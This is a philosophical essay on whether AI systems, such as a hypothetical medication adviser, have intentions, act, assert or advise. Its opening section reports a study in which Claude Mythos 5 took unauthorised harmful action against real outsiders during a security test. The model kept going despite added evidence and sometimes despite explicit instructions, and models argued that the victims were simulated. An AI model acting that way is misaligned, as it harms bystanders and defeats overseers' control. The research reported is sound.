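During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They stopped the model just before the harmful step and added information to the summary of its work so far, indicating that the people were real and outsiders. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually judged that going ahead would be harmful and out of bounds. Even after 16, it went ahead every time it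 was allowed to continue. Six of the seven models tested often took actions that they called harmful when asked about them. This gap between judgement and action depended partly on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers simply asked whether the person was real.

So the added information affected what Mythos 5 said but not what it did. The model may have believed throughout that the act was harmful, but had a stronger aim. It could still have acted for a reason, just as Davidson's man drinks the paint without thinking it worth doing. Or it may have judged the act harmful only when someone asked. When models went ahead, they considered real-world harm in their written reasoning in only 11 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model.

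When the models did consider harm, they often argued that the people were simulated. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument for this, and every one favoured the conclusion that made it acceptable to continue. Honest mistakes should sometimes favour the opposite conclusion. The pattern suggests that the aim was shaping the belief, as a desire does in human wishful thinking. If so, researchers can't treat the belief as an independent cause of the conduct, because both may come from the aim.

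### A causal definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as intending an outcome if the system would no longer have reason to act were that outcome guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow. Watering also leaves a puddle, but she would still water them if the puddle were guaranteed, so the puddle is a side effect.

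In the formal version, a system follows a policy π, a rule that selects its action in each situation. It intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set Y for which some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

E(U; π) ≤ E(U; π̂, with Y held as under π).

E(U) is the system's total expected utility. On the right-hand side, the system follows the alternative policy but still gets the outcomes in Y. To exclude side effects, Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would meet the condition.

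Suppose version C assigns a value of 3 to avoiding a bleed, 1 to the quicker cure that co-trimoxazole offers, and 0 to pleasing the doctor. For simplicity, assume that the tablet certainly avoids a bleed and co-trimoxazole certainly causes one. The tablet then scores 3 and co-trimoxazole scores 1. If the patient were sure to avoid a bleed with either drug, co-trimoxazole would score 4 and the tablet would still score 3, so version C intends to prevent a bleed. If instead the doctor were sure to be pleased with either drug, the original scores would not change, so pleasing her is a side effect.

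Now suppose that version C also assigns 3 to pleasing the doctor. The tablet scores 6. Co-trimoxazole scores 4 if only one outcome is guaranteed, which is still less than the tablet, but it scores 7 if both are, so version C intends both. A researcher who guaranteed only one outcome at a time would see no change in the advice and might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every possible set of outcomes is infeasible.

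The full definition also holds the outcomes fixed only in particular circumstances. A patient who would not have bled on either drug avoids a bleed whatever version C recommends, so version C doesn't intentionally prevent one in that case, even if it was trying to.

This calculation requires knowing what the system believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, in which researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its policy. They told GPT-4 that the user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, its first answer was intended to get the user medical help.

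For version C, the researcher could add that a specialist will manage the warfarin and has made a bleed equally unlikely on either drug. If version C then switched to co-trimoxazole for the quicker cure, that would be evidence that it had recommended the tablet to prevent a bleed. The researcher should also add an irrelevant sentence in a separate run, because a change in wording alone sometimes changes a model's answer. The fixed list in version A would fail the test, since its warning appears whether or not the danger remains.

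Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the full definition if a system always chooses the best policy, whatever researchers change, and switches policy only when it gains by switching. They think GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful, but one of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some dangerous instructions from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user how to make it. More plausibly, naming the explosive made the model notice what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. If so, the added sentence, which was supposed only to hold one outcome fixed, also changed the model's beliefs or goals.

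The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so it would count as intending to warm the room. The test helps to identify which outcome a system is working towards, but a realist will still ask whether a belief and a desire cause the system's behaviour.

### Whether a plan lasts

Ward and colleagues define the intention behind a present choice and set aside intentions for the future. Tests for future intentions can be drawn from Bratman, who held that a plan should persist, resist needless reconsideration and rule out options that conflict with it. Suppose version C recommends on Monday that the patient take the tablet for seven days and have a clotting test on Friday. On Wednesday, a researcher could test for these properties as follows.

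- Ask for the plan again in different words, with no new facts. The advice should stay the same.
- Report that co-trimoxazole now looks far more effective. Version C should reconsider.
- Ask whether the patient can travel from Thursday to Saturday. Version C should point out the clash with the test.
- Change "Friday" to "Saturday" in the stored plan. If later advice follows the change, the stored plan is guiding it. If not, version C may be working everything out afresh from the chart.

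Perrier and Bennett give four reasons to expect language agents to struggle with such tests. The underlying model keeps no record from one exchange to the next, it chooses its words partly at random, small changes of wording can alter its answers, and everything reaches it as text. Perrier and Bennett also distinguish continuity within a session from persistence across sessions. Within the same session, the conversation may still contain Monday's plan on Wednesday. In a new session, version C has only what the program around it saved. If the saved summary leaves out why the test matters, version C may agree to drop the test.

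The lack of memory is less of a problem if the adviser is the whole system and not just the language model. The planning program of 1988 also stored its intentions separately from the part that reasoned. It also doesn't matter much if chance plays a part in the initial choice. Someone who can't decide between two equally good holidays may toss a coin and then fully intend to take the one chosen. But if chance could reverse the choice every time the subject came up, there would be no settled plan.

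Perrier and Bennett do not measure how often plans fail, but they call for such measurements before, during and after deployment. Some indirect evidence from other experiments suggests that models can persist too much. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's study, the most effective hint was the answer placed in the model's own earlier turn, and the models often stuck to that answer even though they had never chosen it. Mythos 5 continued on its course through 16 additions to its summary, and in 3 of 25 further runs it went ahead even though the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to.

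Bratman's norm of stability allows an agent to reconsider a plan when something relevant changes. A language agent could therefore fail to meet the norm by dropping a plan when someone rephrases a question, or by keeping one when there is a strong reason to stop. Researchers have to check what makes the system give up a plan as well as whether the plan lasts.

### Deviant chains in a machine

Davidson's climber had a reason to let go, but it made him let go only by unnerving him. Something similar could happen inside version C. Suppose it believes that the tablet avoids a bleed, and this belief makes the tablet's name more active in the network. The name might then appear in the recommendation just because it was active. The belief would fit the advice and cause it, but its content about bleeding would play no part.

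A researcher could detect this by reversing the belief. If version C came to represent the tablet as causing bleeds, the tablet's name would be just as active, so that activity would still favour the tablet, but a reason to avoid bleeding would now count against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw the same contrast between their two experiments. In one, the edited description of the poem contained the word "mouse", so the edit might only have made that word more likely. In the other, changing "reward" to "penalty" produced odd numbers, which is hard to explain unless what the state represented made the difference.

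The Anthropic researchers found another example in 2025. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This is what we should expect if the model was using the content of the representation.

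When Goel and colleagues hinted to Claude 3.5 Haiku that the user meant harm, the result looked more like the climber's nervousness. The model's accuracy fell to about 50% on questions with two possible answers. If it had been giving wrong answers on purpose, it could have got nearly all of them wrong. A score close to chance suggests that the hint disrupted its answers without directing them towards any goal, although a model could also choose to answer at random.

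Ward and colleagues discuss a classic case of deviance. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Their definition correctly classes the killing as unintentional, because Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was. But suppose Louis recognises his uncle in the road, and the shock makes him lose control of the car. The killing is still unintentional, but now the reason is that he never chose to swerve. The definition starts from a policy that the agent has chosen, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular output was a choice or a malfunction.

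Some philosophers require the behaviour to be sensitive to changed conditions, which would exclude the shocked driver and many faults in version C. For instance, stock advice inserted by a safety filter won't change when the chart shows that bleeding is no longer a danger. But the sensitivity has to be of the right kind. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward links agency to robust adaptation towards coherent goals across many environments, and contrasts this with systems that respond to accidental features of a prompt.

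Even robust adaptation doesn't exclude every deviant chain. A second model might read version C's draft, decide independently whether to accept it, and write the advice that the doctor sees. The advice would respond to version C's reasons in every test, but the second model would be the one acting on them. If the hospital counted both models as parts of one adviser, the same chain might be an ordinary way for that adviser to reach a decision. So whether a chain is deviant can depend on what we count as part of the system.

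In version B, the dosing model, the causal chain from internal states to advice could go wrong in fewer places. If a researcher raised the model's internal estimate of the patient's bleeding risk and the dose of warfarin fell by a suitable amount, the estimate would almost certainly be guiding the dose. It would still be unclear whether the estimate is a belief and whether version B wants anything. There is a stronger case that version C has beliefs and desires, but version C goes through many more steps to produce its advice, and at any of them the recommendation could stop depending on the reasons that seem to support it.

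## Whether giving advice is itself an action

Suppose version C's own beliefs and desires caused it, in the right way, to recommend the once-daily tablet. Making that recommendation then seems to be an action, even though the doctor still has to prescribe the tablet, because we count giving advice as an action when people do it. A pharmacist who tells the doctor "I would use the tablet" has advised her even if she ignores him and prescribes co-trimoxazole.

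Philosophers call promising, asserting and advising speech acts, because people do these things by speaking. Advising the doctor, unlike persuading her, doesn't require her agreement. Kim (2025) argues in *How to Guide with Words* that advice can succeed as advice without "uptake", the hearer's recognition of what the speaker is doing. On Davidson's theory, the pharmacist's action is the movement of his mouth, and "advising the doctor" is one description of it. Whether version C performs the action of advising therefore depends on whether it puts its recommendations on the screen intentionally, and whether doing so amounts to advising. It doesn't have to carry them out.

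### Informing, warning, recommending and advising

Longin's informing and recommending modes cover only part of what advisers do with words. Four verbs are worth separating.

- To inform someone is to give her a fact and leave her to work out what follows, as in "Co-trimoxazole interacts with warfarin".
- To warn her is to present something as a danger to her or to what she cares about, as in "This could make your patient bleed".
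- To recommend is to propose an option, as in "Use the once-daily tablet".
- To advise is to help her with a decision that remains hers, by any of these means or by others.

The wording alone doesn't settle whether a speaker is recommending something or only stating a fact. In an example from *Thinking Together* (Habgood-Coote 2024), Ruth tells Mark that there are frogs on the cycle path. She may be recommending that he avoid it, but if he doesn't know that the frogs are endangered, he may think she is only telling him about the frogs.

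Advice also differs from an order. Suppose a parent tells a teenager to be home by 10:30 and not to drink more than two beers, but only the curfew is a house rule. If the teenager can show that a third beer would do no harm, the parent should withdraw the advice about drinking. The curfew stands even if it is pointless, because the parent's authority gives the teenager a reason to obey. Advice must rest on reasons the hearer already has. So if the hospital's software blocked prescriptions for co-trimoxazole, version A's message would no longer be just advice, even if its wording stayed the same.

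### What advising requires of the adviser

John Searle wrote in 1969 that advising is "more like telling you what is best for you" than like making a request. On this view, an adviser asserts something that bears on the hearer's decision and presents herself as believing it. She need not believe it, since a poisoner who recommends co-trimoxazole as safe has still given advice, but she must be capable of belief. Version A, the fixed list of drug pairs, probably isn't capable of belief. The output of Version B, the dosing model, is also ambiguous. "5 mg" could mean that similar doses worked for similar patients, or that this patient should take 5 mg. Nothing in the model settles which meaning is right, though the hospital's label beside the number might. Version C, which writes whole sentences, has the best claim to beliefs.

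Searle later classed advising as a directive, a speech act that aims to get the hearer to do something. According to Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, an adviser expresses a belief that the action is in the hearer's interest and an intention that the hearer treat this belief as a reason to act. Kim calls moral advice a "hearer-first" directive because it guides the hearer for her own sake and invites her to deliberate instead of demanding that she comply.

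Versions A and B can't meet this requirement because nothing in them represents the doctor, so they can't intend her to do anything. Version C at least responds to what she writes. A researcher could tell it that the doctor has already chosen the tablet. If it then stopped arguing for the tablet and began discussing the length of treatment, that would be some evidence that it had been trying to influence her choice.

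Hinchman's *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005) describes a more demanding kind of advice, in which the adviser speaks from a perspective of care for the hearer and invites her trust. If version C's only goal is to answer well, it can't give this kind of advice.

Some advice requires less. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. Habgood-Coote applies the same test to advice. "I advise you to use the tablet, but I don't believe you should" sounds similarly absurd. But "I advise you to use the tablet, but I don't want you to" makes sense. A pharmacist with shares in a rival company might say it, for example. So a recommendation expresses a belief about what the hearer should do, but not a desire that she do it. Version C would still need some pro attitude to act, but it could be indifferent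 to whether the doctor follows its advice.

Habgood-Coote rejects both the assertive and the directive accounts because advising takes too many forms. A financial adviser may state relevant facts without recommending anything. A friend may advise someone who is thinking of moving away just by asking what his partner thinks and how they would cope with the distance. According to Habgood-Coote, these cases share a kind of joint practical thinking. The two people treat the problem as if it were shared, but the problem, the reasons that bear on it and the final decision all remain the advisee's. In another example, Hannah draws up a marathon plan for Tariq, and he decides to follow it. When she starts ringing him early in the morning to make sure he trains, she has gone beyond advising.

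On this account, an adviser need not know more than the advisee, but she must grasp his problem and work from his aims. The doctor deliberates alone when she consults version A or B, as she would if she consulted a thermometer. Version C's question about whether the patient has bled before could be part of joint thinking, even if version C never went on to name a drug. But Habgood-Coote describes the sharing as a pretence. People pretend on purpose, and it is unclear what it would mean for version C to treat a problem as shared while recognising that it is not. A weaker account, which Habgood-Coote also considers, requires only that the adviser apply her ability to deliberate to someone else's problem. Version C could more easily meet this requirement, provided it used the patient's priorities and not its own.

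Models' advice can also differ in kind from people's. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared advice from an online community with advice from language models. The community gave people permission to act, with phrases like "you can leave", while the models tended to state what people were entitled to, such as a partner who respects them. People who ask for such advice often know what they deserve and lack only permission. But a difference in what models usually write doesn't show that they can't recommend anything.

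### Whether a machine can assert

Much advice consists of assertions, and philosophers have argued more about machine assertion than about machine advice. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give three reasons for thinking that chatbots assert. First, part of the function of chatbots' output is to inform people. Second, chatbots seem to switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories, and we object to a falsehood in an answer but not in a story. Third, chatbots defend and explain what they have written, and retract it when someone shows that it is wrong. Version A shares only the function of informing people.

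One objection is that chatbots lack the intentions that speech requires. If ants happened to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they would not have asserted anything, because they didn't intend to say anything. Paul Grice's account requires more than an intention to say something. The speaker must intend to produce a belief in the hearer, intend the hearer to recognise that intention, and intend the recognition to be part of why the hearer forms the belief.

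Williams and Bayne reply that Grice's conditions may be too strict even for adults, who often talk without tracking each other's minds so closely. They also cite experiments by Eric Todd and colleagues, who found internal states in language models that represent tasks such as translating into Spanish. By changing these states, the researchers could start or interrupt the task. This is evidence of something like an intention to perform a task, which is different from an intention to get the doctor to believe something.

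Moore's paradox can be used to test whether models understand what assertion requires of a speaker. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether it made sense for someone called Robin to say things like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". The models accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. They also distinguished asserting from reading aloud, since they accepted the sentences much more often when Robin was reading the first part from a worksheet and adding her own comment. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on (compared with 6 for ordinary sentences) and by 40 without it (compared with 15).

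The researchers then asked the models what various speakers could say. If a speaker's evidence showed that the gate was closed but she believed it was open, the models answered that she could say only that it was not closed. But when asked who might say the paradoxical sentence, they included this same speaker. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models are recalling a rule about which sentences are odd, not working out what a speaker would have to believe to say them. This is a reason to doubt that version C understands itself to be vouching for what it says, but it doesn't prove that version C can't make assertions, because young children make statements long before they could pass a test like this.

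In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue against machine assertion without relying on intentions. They hold that an asserter must produce output whose function is to describe things, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models that developers have fine-tuned to be correct may meet the first requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn think they fail the second. Sanctioning a speaker involves keeping track of her credibility. She must be sensitive to losing it, and the loss must be bad for her. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report errors. It responds to losing credibility, but the loss isn't bad for it, and we wouldn't say that users had punished it. They argue that a chatbot is in the same position unless it is conscious or cares about something.

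The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* similarly holds that people who assert something in public should stake some reputation on it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that people assess a model's output as they assess one another's claims, while the model takes on no commitments. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines accountability as being open to requests for information, discussion and sanctions. By this definition, the doctor can hold version C partly accountable. She can question it and argue with it, although its answers may misreport why it recommended the tablet. It is hard to see how she could punish it.

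Williams and Bayne respond that losing credibility isn't bad for toddlers in any robust sense either, yet a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today comes close to asserting something. They call this "proto-assertion" and think chatbots do it too, with a different mix of abilities. Others, such as Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, deny that speech acts come in degrees. The requirement that losing credibility be bad for the speaker also raises the question of desires again. If version C favours approval, as some models seem to, losing the doctor's trust would frustrate that preference, though Butlin and Viebahn may mean something more by "caring".

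Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest in *Making AI Intelligible* that existing theories of assertion are modelled too closely on people, and that a more abstract theory could include machines. Williams and Bayne object that nobody has yet built such a theory and shown it to be better than existing ones. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) proposes instead that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, and that we learn from them by playing along with the fiction that someone is speaking. This explains why talking to version C feels like a conversation, but it implies that version C differs from a calculator only because it is a better prop in that fiction.

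Even if Butlin and Viebahn are right, version C may still act. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding rehearsal doesn't marry anyone, but still speaks on purpose. Version C could likewise put a recommendation on the screen intentionally without asserting anything, and that would be an action. Whether we can sanction version C affects which speech acts it can perform, but it doesn't affect whether it can act.

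### Speaking for someone else

Perhaps machines speak only on behalf of people. In Philip Nickel's example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She says the words, but he makes the request. This describes version A well, because pharmacists wrote its warnings and decided when they should appear. Nobody chose version B's dose for this patient, but the hospital could endorse in advance every dose the system recommends. Similarly, Green and Michel describe a police department that stands behind the traffic fines its AI system issues. If a patient consults version C's language model at home, it is much harder to say whose assertion she is reading, because no one at the company that made the model has considered her case.

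*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026) describes a 2024 ruling in which a US federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. Some philosophers object that such algorithms merely predict what users will like. Brown replies that a company can express a view by choosing what to predict. On this reasoning, a hospital expresses its priorities if it sets up version B to minimise bleeding rather than cost. But the hospital is then expressing a view about doses in general, not asserting that this patient should take 5 mg.

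Butlin and Viebahn also argue that someone who reads out a script only conveys another person's assertion, while a spokesperson who chooses her own words makes assertions about what the person she represents thinks. Version C composes its own replies, so it is more like the spokesperson, who needs beliefs and is open to sanctions. The proxy view therefore still faces the original objections.

The hospital could still accept responsibility for whatever version C writes, much as someone who signs a blank cheque is liable for the amount without having chosen it. But accepting liability doesn't give the patient a reason to believe the advice. Jülich (2026) argues in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* that when machines give definite answers on high-stakes matters, people must be able to identify and challenge the grounds for those answers.

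### The doctor who always accepts

Suppose a doctor has approved every one of version C's recommendations for a year. Her record doesn't show how much she contributed, because she may have checked each recommendation and agreed with it, or she may have clicked "approve" without reading. The hospital could find out by having the system recommend co-trimoxazole for a fictitious patient on warfarin. If she rejected it, that would suggest that her judgement had been controlling the prescriptions, even though she had never needed to change one.

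If she approved the recommendation without reading it, she would still have acted, because she would have clicked on purpose, perhaps following a policy of deferring to a system she considers more reliable than herself. She would have intentionally approved the recommendation, but she would not have intentionally given a patient on warfarin a drug that interacts with it.

Her choice doesn't break the causal chain, because version C's output still explains why a patient gets one drug and not another. It is less clear whether this means version C put the patient on that drug. Davidson was undecided about similar cases involving two people. In any case, her habit can't turn the output into an action if it wasn't one already, just as a doctor who always chose drugs by tossing a coin would not make the coin an agent.

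If the output is an action, what version C was trying to bring about partly determines how far the consequences count as things it did. Version C might represent the doctor as someone who approves everything, and word its recommendation so that she won't stop to read it. The prescription would then come about as planned, which is a good reason to say that version C brought it about intentionally. But version C would no longer be leaving the decision to her, so on Habgood-Coote's account it would not be advising her. An adviser's role resembles advising less as its control over the outcome increases.

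Constant acceptance doesn't make the prescription a joint action either. Eric Wiland argues from legal cases that adviser and advisee sometimes take part in a shared activity. Habgood-Coote replies that what is called "advising" in such cases may actually be a command or a joint decision. The prescription case may also fail Bratman's conditions for a shared intention, because a doctor who clicks without reading need not intend to act together with version C.

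An adviser can still deserve some of the credit for a decision. Habgood-Coote thinks that a friend whose questions help someone think well deserves partial credit for his decision, whereas a friend who cheers him up with a game of tennis has only made good thinking easier. If Version C can advise at all, it might deserve partial credit in this way when the doctor thinks through its recommendation, but not when she clicks without reading, because she then does no thinking for it to improve. Psychologists have run experiments on the separate question of how people actually divide responsibility between a person and a machine.

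The doctor may also pass the recommendation on to her patient. Hinchman discusses a speaker who relays someone else's judgement without making her own. Such a speaker may invite the hearer to trust that the other person holds this view, but not to trust that it is correct. The doctor does something similar if she says "The system recommends this tablet". If she says "I recommend this tablet", she presents the judgement as her own and the patient can hold her to it. But if the patient asks why, a doctor who never read the recommendation can't give the reasons that led to it.

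## Accounts of agency that need no mental states

A bacterium that swims towards sugar presumably has no beliefs, yet it seems to act in a way that a grain of sand drifting in the same water does not. Several philosophers have tried to define agency to include cases like the bacterium, without requiring the mental states that Davidson and Bratman require. If one of these definitions is right, version C could be an agent even if it has no beliefs or desires, and perhaps versions A and B could be too.

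### Minimal agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) describes an agent as a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde hoped nobody would dispute this description, and they drew three conditions for agency from it.

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so no observer has to draw the boundary.
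- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of changes in how it and its environment interact.
- Normativity: the system regulates that interaction by norms it generates itself, and can therefore succeed or fail by its own standard.

Each condition excludes some cases. Gas in a container has no identity of its own, because only the container holds it together. A kitten gets the warmth it needs through its mother's activity, not its own. Someone with a Parkinson's tremor is the source of the movement, but no norm guides it. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs its own membrane, it changes how its flagella turn, and the sugar helps to keep it alive.

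The second condition was the hardest to define. It can't depend on who supplies the energy, since a gliding bird supplies very little. Statistical influence doesn't work well either, because a person who dives off a cliff and one who falls off it move in much the same way on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore used three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that constrain their interaction. The first two equations treat system and environment alike. The third introduces an asymmetry, because the system's state changes p, which is part of Q, during some interval T. For example, a diver who pushes off a rock with their legs changes the condition from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls them down.

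Longin argues that all AI systems meet the three conditions. Their hardware or software distinguishes them from their surroundings, they use computing resources to affect those surroundings, and their developers program them to reduce errors, earn rewards or perform some function. But this argument fails under Longin's own summary of the conditions, in which the boundary can't depend on an observer and the system must generate its own norms. Pharmacists chose the norm that version A serves, and the hospital decided which files make up version A. Barandiaran and colleagues compare such cases to a "workplace" made up of a table, a lamp and a computer, which counts as one thing only because someone finds it useful to group them.

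Their stricter reading follows from their full definition, which rests on self-maintenance. An agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on another and supports another, so any one of them would run down in isolation. The agent also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going. Its norms come from this need to maintain itself, since whatever threatens the network is bad for it. A thermostat fails this test because somebody else chose the temperature and a warm room does nothing to sustain the thermostat. Version B also fails, because it would go on running exactly as before if it recommended a fatal dose.

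The hospital would withdraw version B if it recommended a few fatal doses, so good advice arguably helps it survive. But the staff would respond to the danger, while nothing inside version B would change to prevent the withdrawal. Nor does anything inside it depend on the advice being right.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, minimal agency requires metabolism, so no artificial system can have it. The 2009 paper is less strict. It treats life as sufficient but not necessary for agency, and allows that habits, patterns of brain activity or social processes could also form self-sustaining networks. The paper therefore conflicts with Longin's view of existing machines, but it doesn't rule out agency in every possible machine.

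In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) found that language models fail the conditions of individuality and normativity and partly meet the condition of asymmetry. The models fail on individuality because it is unclear whether the individual would be the text in process, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is running. They fail on normativity because developers supply the measure of error that shapes them. They partly meet asymmetry because each word a model writes becomes part of its next input, and programs that add memory, plans and tools can use this to steer the model's later steps. For Barandiaran and Almendros, recommending a tablet is therefore a "task", a neutral word for something that a pharmacist does by acting and version C does by carrying out operations.

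Part of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that ChatGPT never notices its mistakes unless prompted, but current reasoning models often correct their own steps without being asked. They could answer that training has given the models' output the structure of purposeful work, but that nothing is at stake for the models if the work goes wrong.

Critics can ask why an agent should have to keep itself going. A doctor who risks her life treating patients in an epidemic is certainly acting. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that a person's norms also come from the network of habits that makes up her identity, so they can reply that the doctor may be endangering her body to remain the kind of doctor she is. This deals with the human case but makes it harder to exclude machines, because a language agent's stored memories shape its plans, and carrying out those plans adds to the memories. To exclude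 it, a defender of minimal agency would have to find another difference, perhaps that human habits fade when we stop acting on them, while a stored file stays the same.

Some treat the conditions as a matter of degree. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium in Montreal where Clémence Bergerot applied nearly the same three conditions to reinforcement learning. She found rudimentary forms of all three, since such systems learn by interacting with an environment and adjust their behavior to earn rewards. But their designers specify the rewards and set the boundary between system and environment.

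### Agency at a level of abstraction

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argue in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004) that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer has chosen to consider. At a given level, an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, none of which requires beliefs, desires or even goals. Something is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, autonomous if it can change its state without responding directly to something outside it, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

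A chess program that learns from its games can count as an agent at one level and not at another. If we watch a single game, the program answers moves and works through positions by itself, but its way of playing stays the same, so it isn't adaptable. If we watch it for a year, its play changes in response to its opponents, and it counts as an agent. If we then read the code, we find that one fixed learning rule produced every change, so at this level the program is again not adaptable.

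Version A changes state only when an order arrives, so it isn't autonomous, and neither is version B, even if the hospital retrains it every month. Version C, however, may take many steps between the doctor's messages in a single conversation, and what she tells it changes how it responds later. To the doctor it is an agent, but an engineer who sees only fixed weights processing a growing text can truthfully say it isn't one.

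A thermostat is not an agent under this account because it switches only when the temperature changes. But the account still counts many systems as agents. For example, a spam filter that sorts its stored examples overnight and revises its own rules would be an agent when described at a suitable level.

One objection is that this makes agency depend on who is looking. Floridi and Sanders can answer that we choose a level for a purpose, and that once we have chosen it, the facts settle whether the conditions hold. People also stop looking like agents if we describe them molecule by molecule. This reply shows that the choice need not be arbitrary, but it leaves us with two correct answers about version C, and we can't tell which one matters until we know what the answer is for. Barandiaran and colleagues would add that the observer who picks the level is also an agent. If being an agent always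 depended on an observer, we would need a second observer to account for the first, and so on without end.

Barandiaran and Almendros object that Floridi's view is too liberal. Someone who reaches for a bicycle acts and someone blown towards it by the wind does not, and they think the difference lies in intention and purpose. By their account, Floridi's later work explains agency as the capability to do something and the ability to do it without outside control, and describes systems like ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence". At the Montreal symposium, Barandiaran proposed nearly the reverse, that AI is intelligence without agency.

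Much of this disagreement is about what the word "agent" means. Floridi calls something an agent if it gets things done independently, while Barandiaran reserves the term for systems to which the outcome matters. Both could accept that version C can produce a sound recommendation and that it is unaffected if the patient bleeds.

### Scales, profiles and thresholds

Longin proposed a scale with minimal agency at the bottom and Davidson's intentional agency at the top. The level between them is based on the "minimal theory of mind" that Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly developed to explain how infants and apes track what others believe. A system at this level links others' movements to goals, registers where someone encountered an object, and expects that person to act as if it were still there. Longin thought that recommendation systems don't reach this level because developers build them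 for a set task. Belief-desire-intention programs don't reach it either, because they track the world without attributing goals to anyone else.

That verdict is doubtful for version C. Suppose the doctor last read the chart on Monday, when it listed warfarin, and the pharmacy stopped the warfarin on Tuesday. Version C might well predict that she will still avoid co-trimoxazole. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) note that some researchers think large models have acquired a theory of mind, while others attribute such successes to shallow patterns in the text. In any case, this is an odd test of agency, because a spider that hunts alone might fail it, and software that predicts where pedestrians are heading might pass much of it without acting on its predictions.

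A single scale also can't describe a system that is strong in one respect and weak in another, so Dung uses five dimensions in *Understanding Artificial Agency*.

- Goal-directedness: there are states that the system aims for in many situations and maintains when something disturbs them.
- Autonomy: it starts its own activity and, at a higher level, relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
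- Efficacy: it affects the world without anyone else's mediation.
- Planning: it has learned that some results are worth having for what they make possible later.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons.

Goal-directedness is the basic dimension, and a system without any is not an agent. Bacteria and chess engines have some, but pocket calculators don't, because they don't seek or maintain any state. Dung doesn't place thermostats or medication advisers on these dimensions, but the definitions suggest roughly the following placements.

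| Dimension | Thermostat | Version B | Version C as adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Doubtful | Present |
| Autonomy | Minimal | None | None until someone prompts it |
| Efficacy | High | None | None |
| Planning | None | None | Some |
| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed |

A thermostat scores higher than version C on two dimensions but lower on planning. Dung counts one system as more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so neither the thermostat nor version C ranks above the other.

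The efficacy dimension counts against advisers. A system that only gives information to a person who then acts has no efficacy, and it gains some once it controls the outcome while a person supervises. On this account, unlike Davidson's, the prescription chatbot in Utah would become more of an agent once doctors stopped reviewing its orders. One could object that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, is no less an agent than anyone else. Dung accepts that she lacks efficacy but points out that she scores highly on the other dimensions. That is a fair answer, but it also means that low efficacy alone can't show that an adviser isn't an agent.

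Chai and Railton describe an agent's profile by seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-detecting light switch has hardly any of them. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has a low agency profile, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust. By this standard, version A is close to the light switch. Version B resembles systems that identify objects in images. Chai and Railton note that people don't usually regard those systems as agents, because they only predict and classify.

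They attribute agency more readily than Dung does to systems that act through people. One of their examples is a pair of smart glasses that guides the wearer through a job, monitors what she does and adapts its instructions to the result. They call this "situated agency", although only the wearer touches anything. Version C would have situated agency if it tracked the patient's clotting results and changed its advice in response. It would have much less if it answered one question and received no information about what happened next. On this account, agency depends on whether the adviser receives information about the consequences of its advice, which it can do even if a doctor makes every decision.

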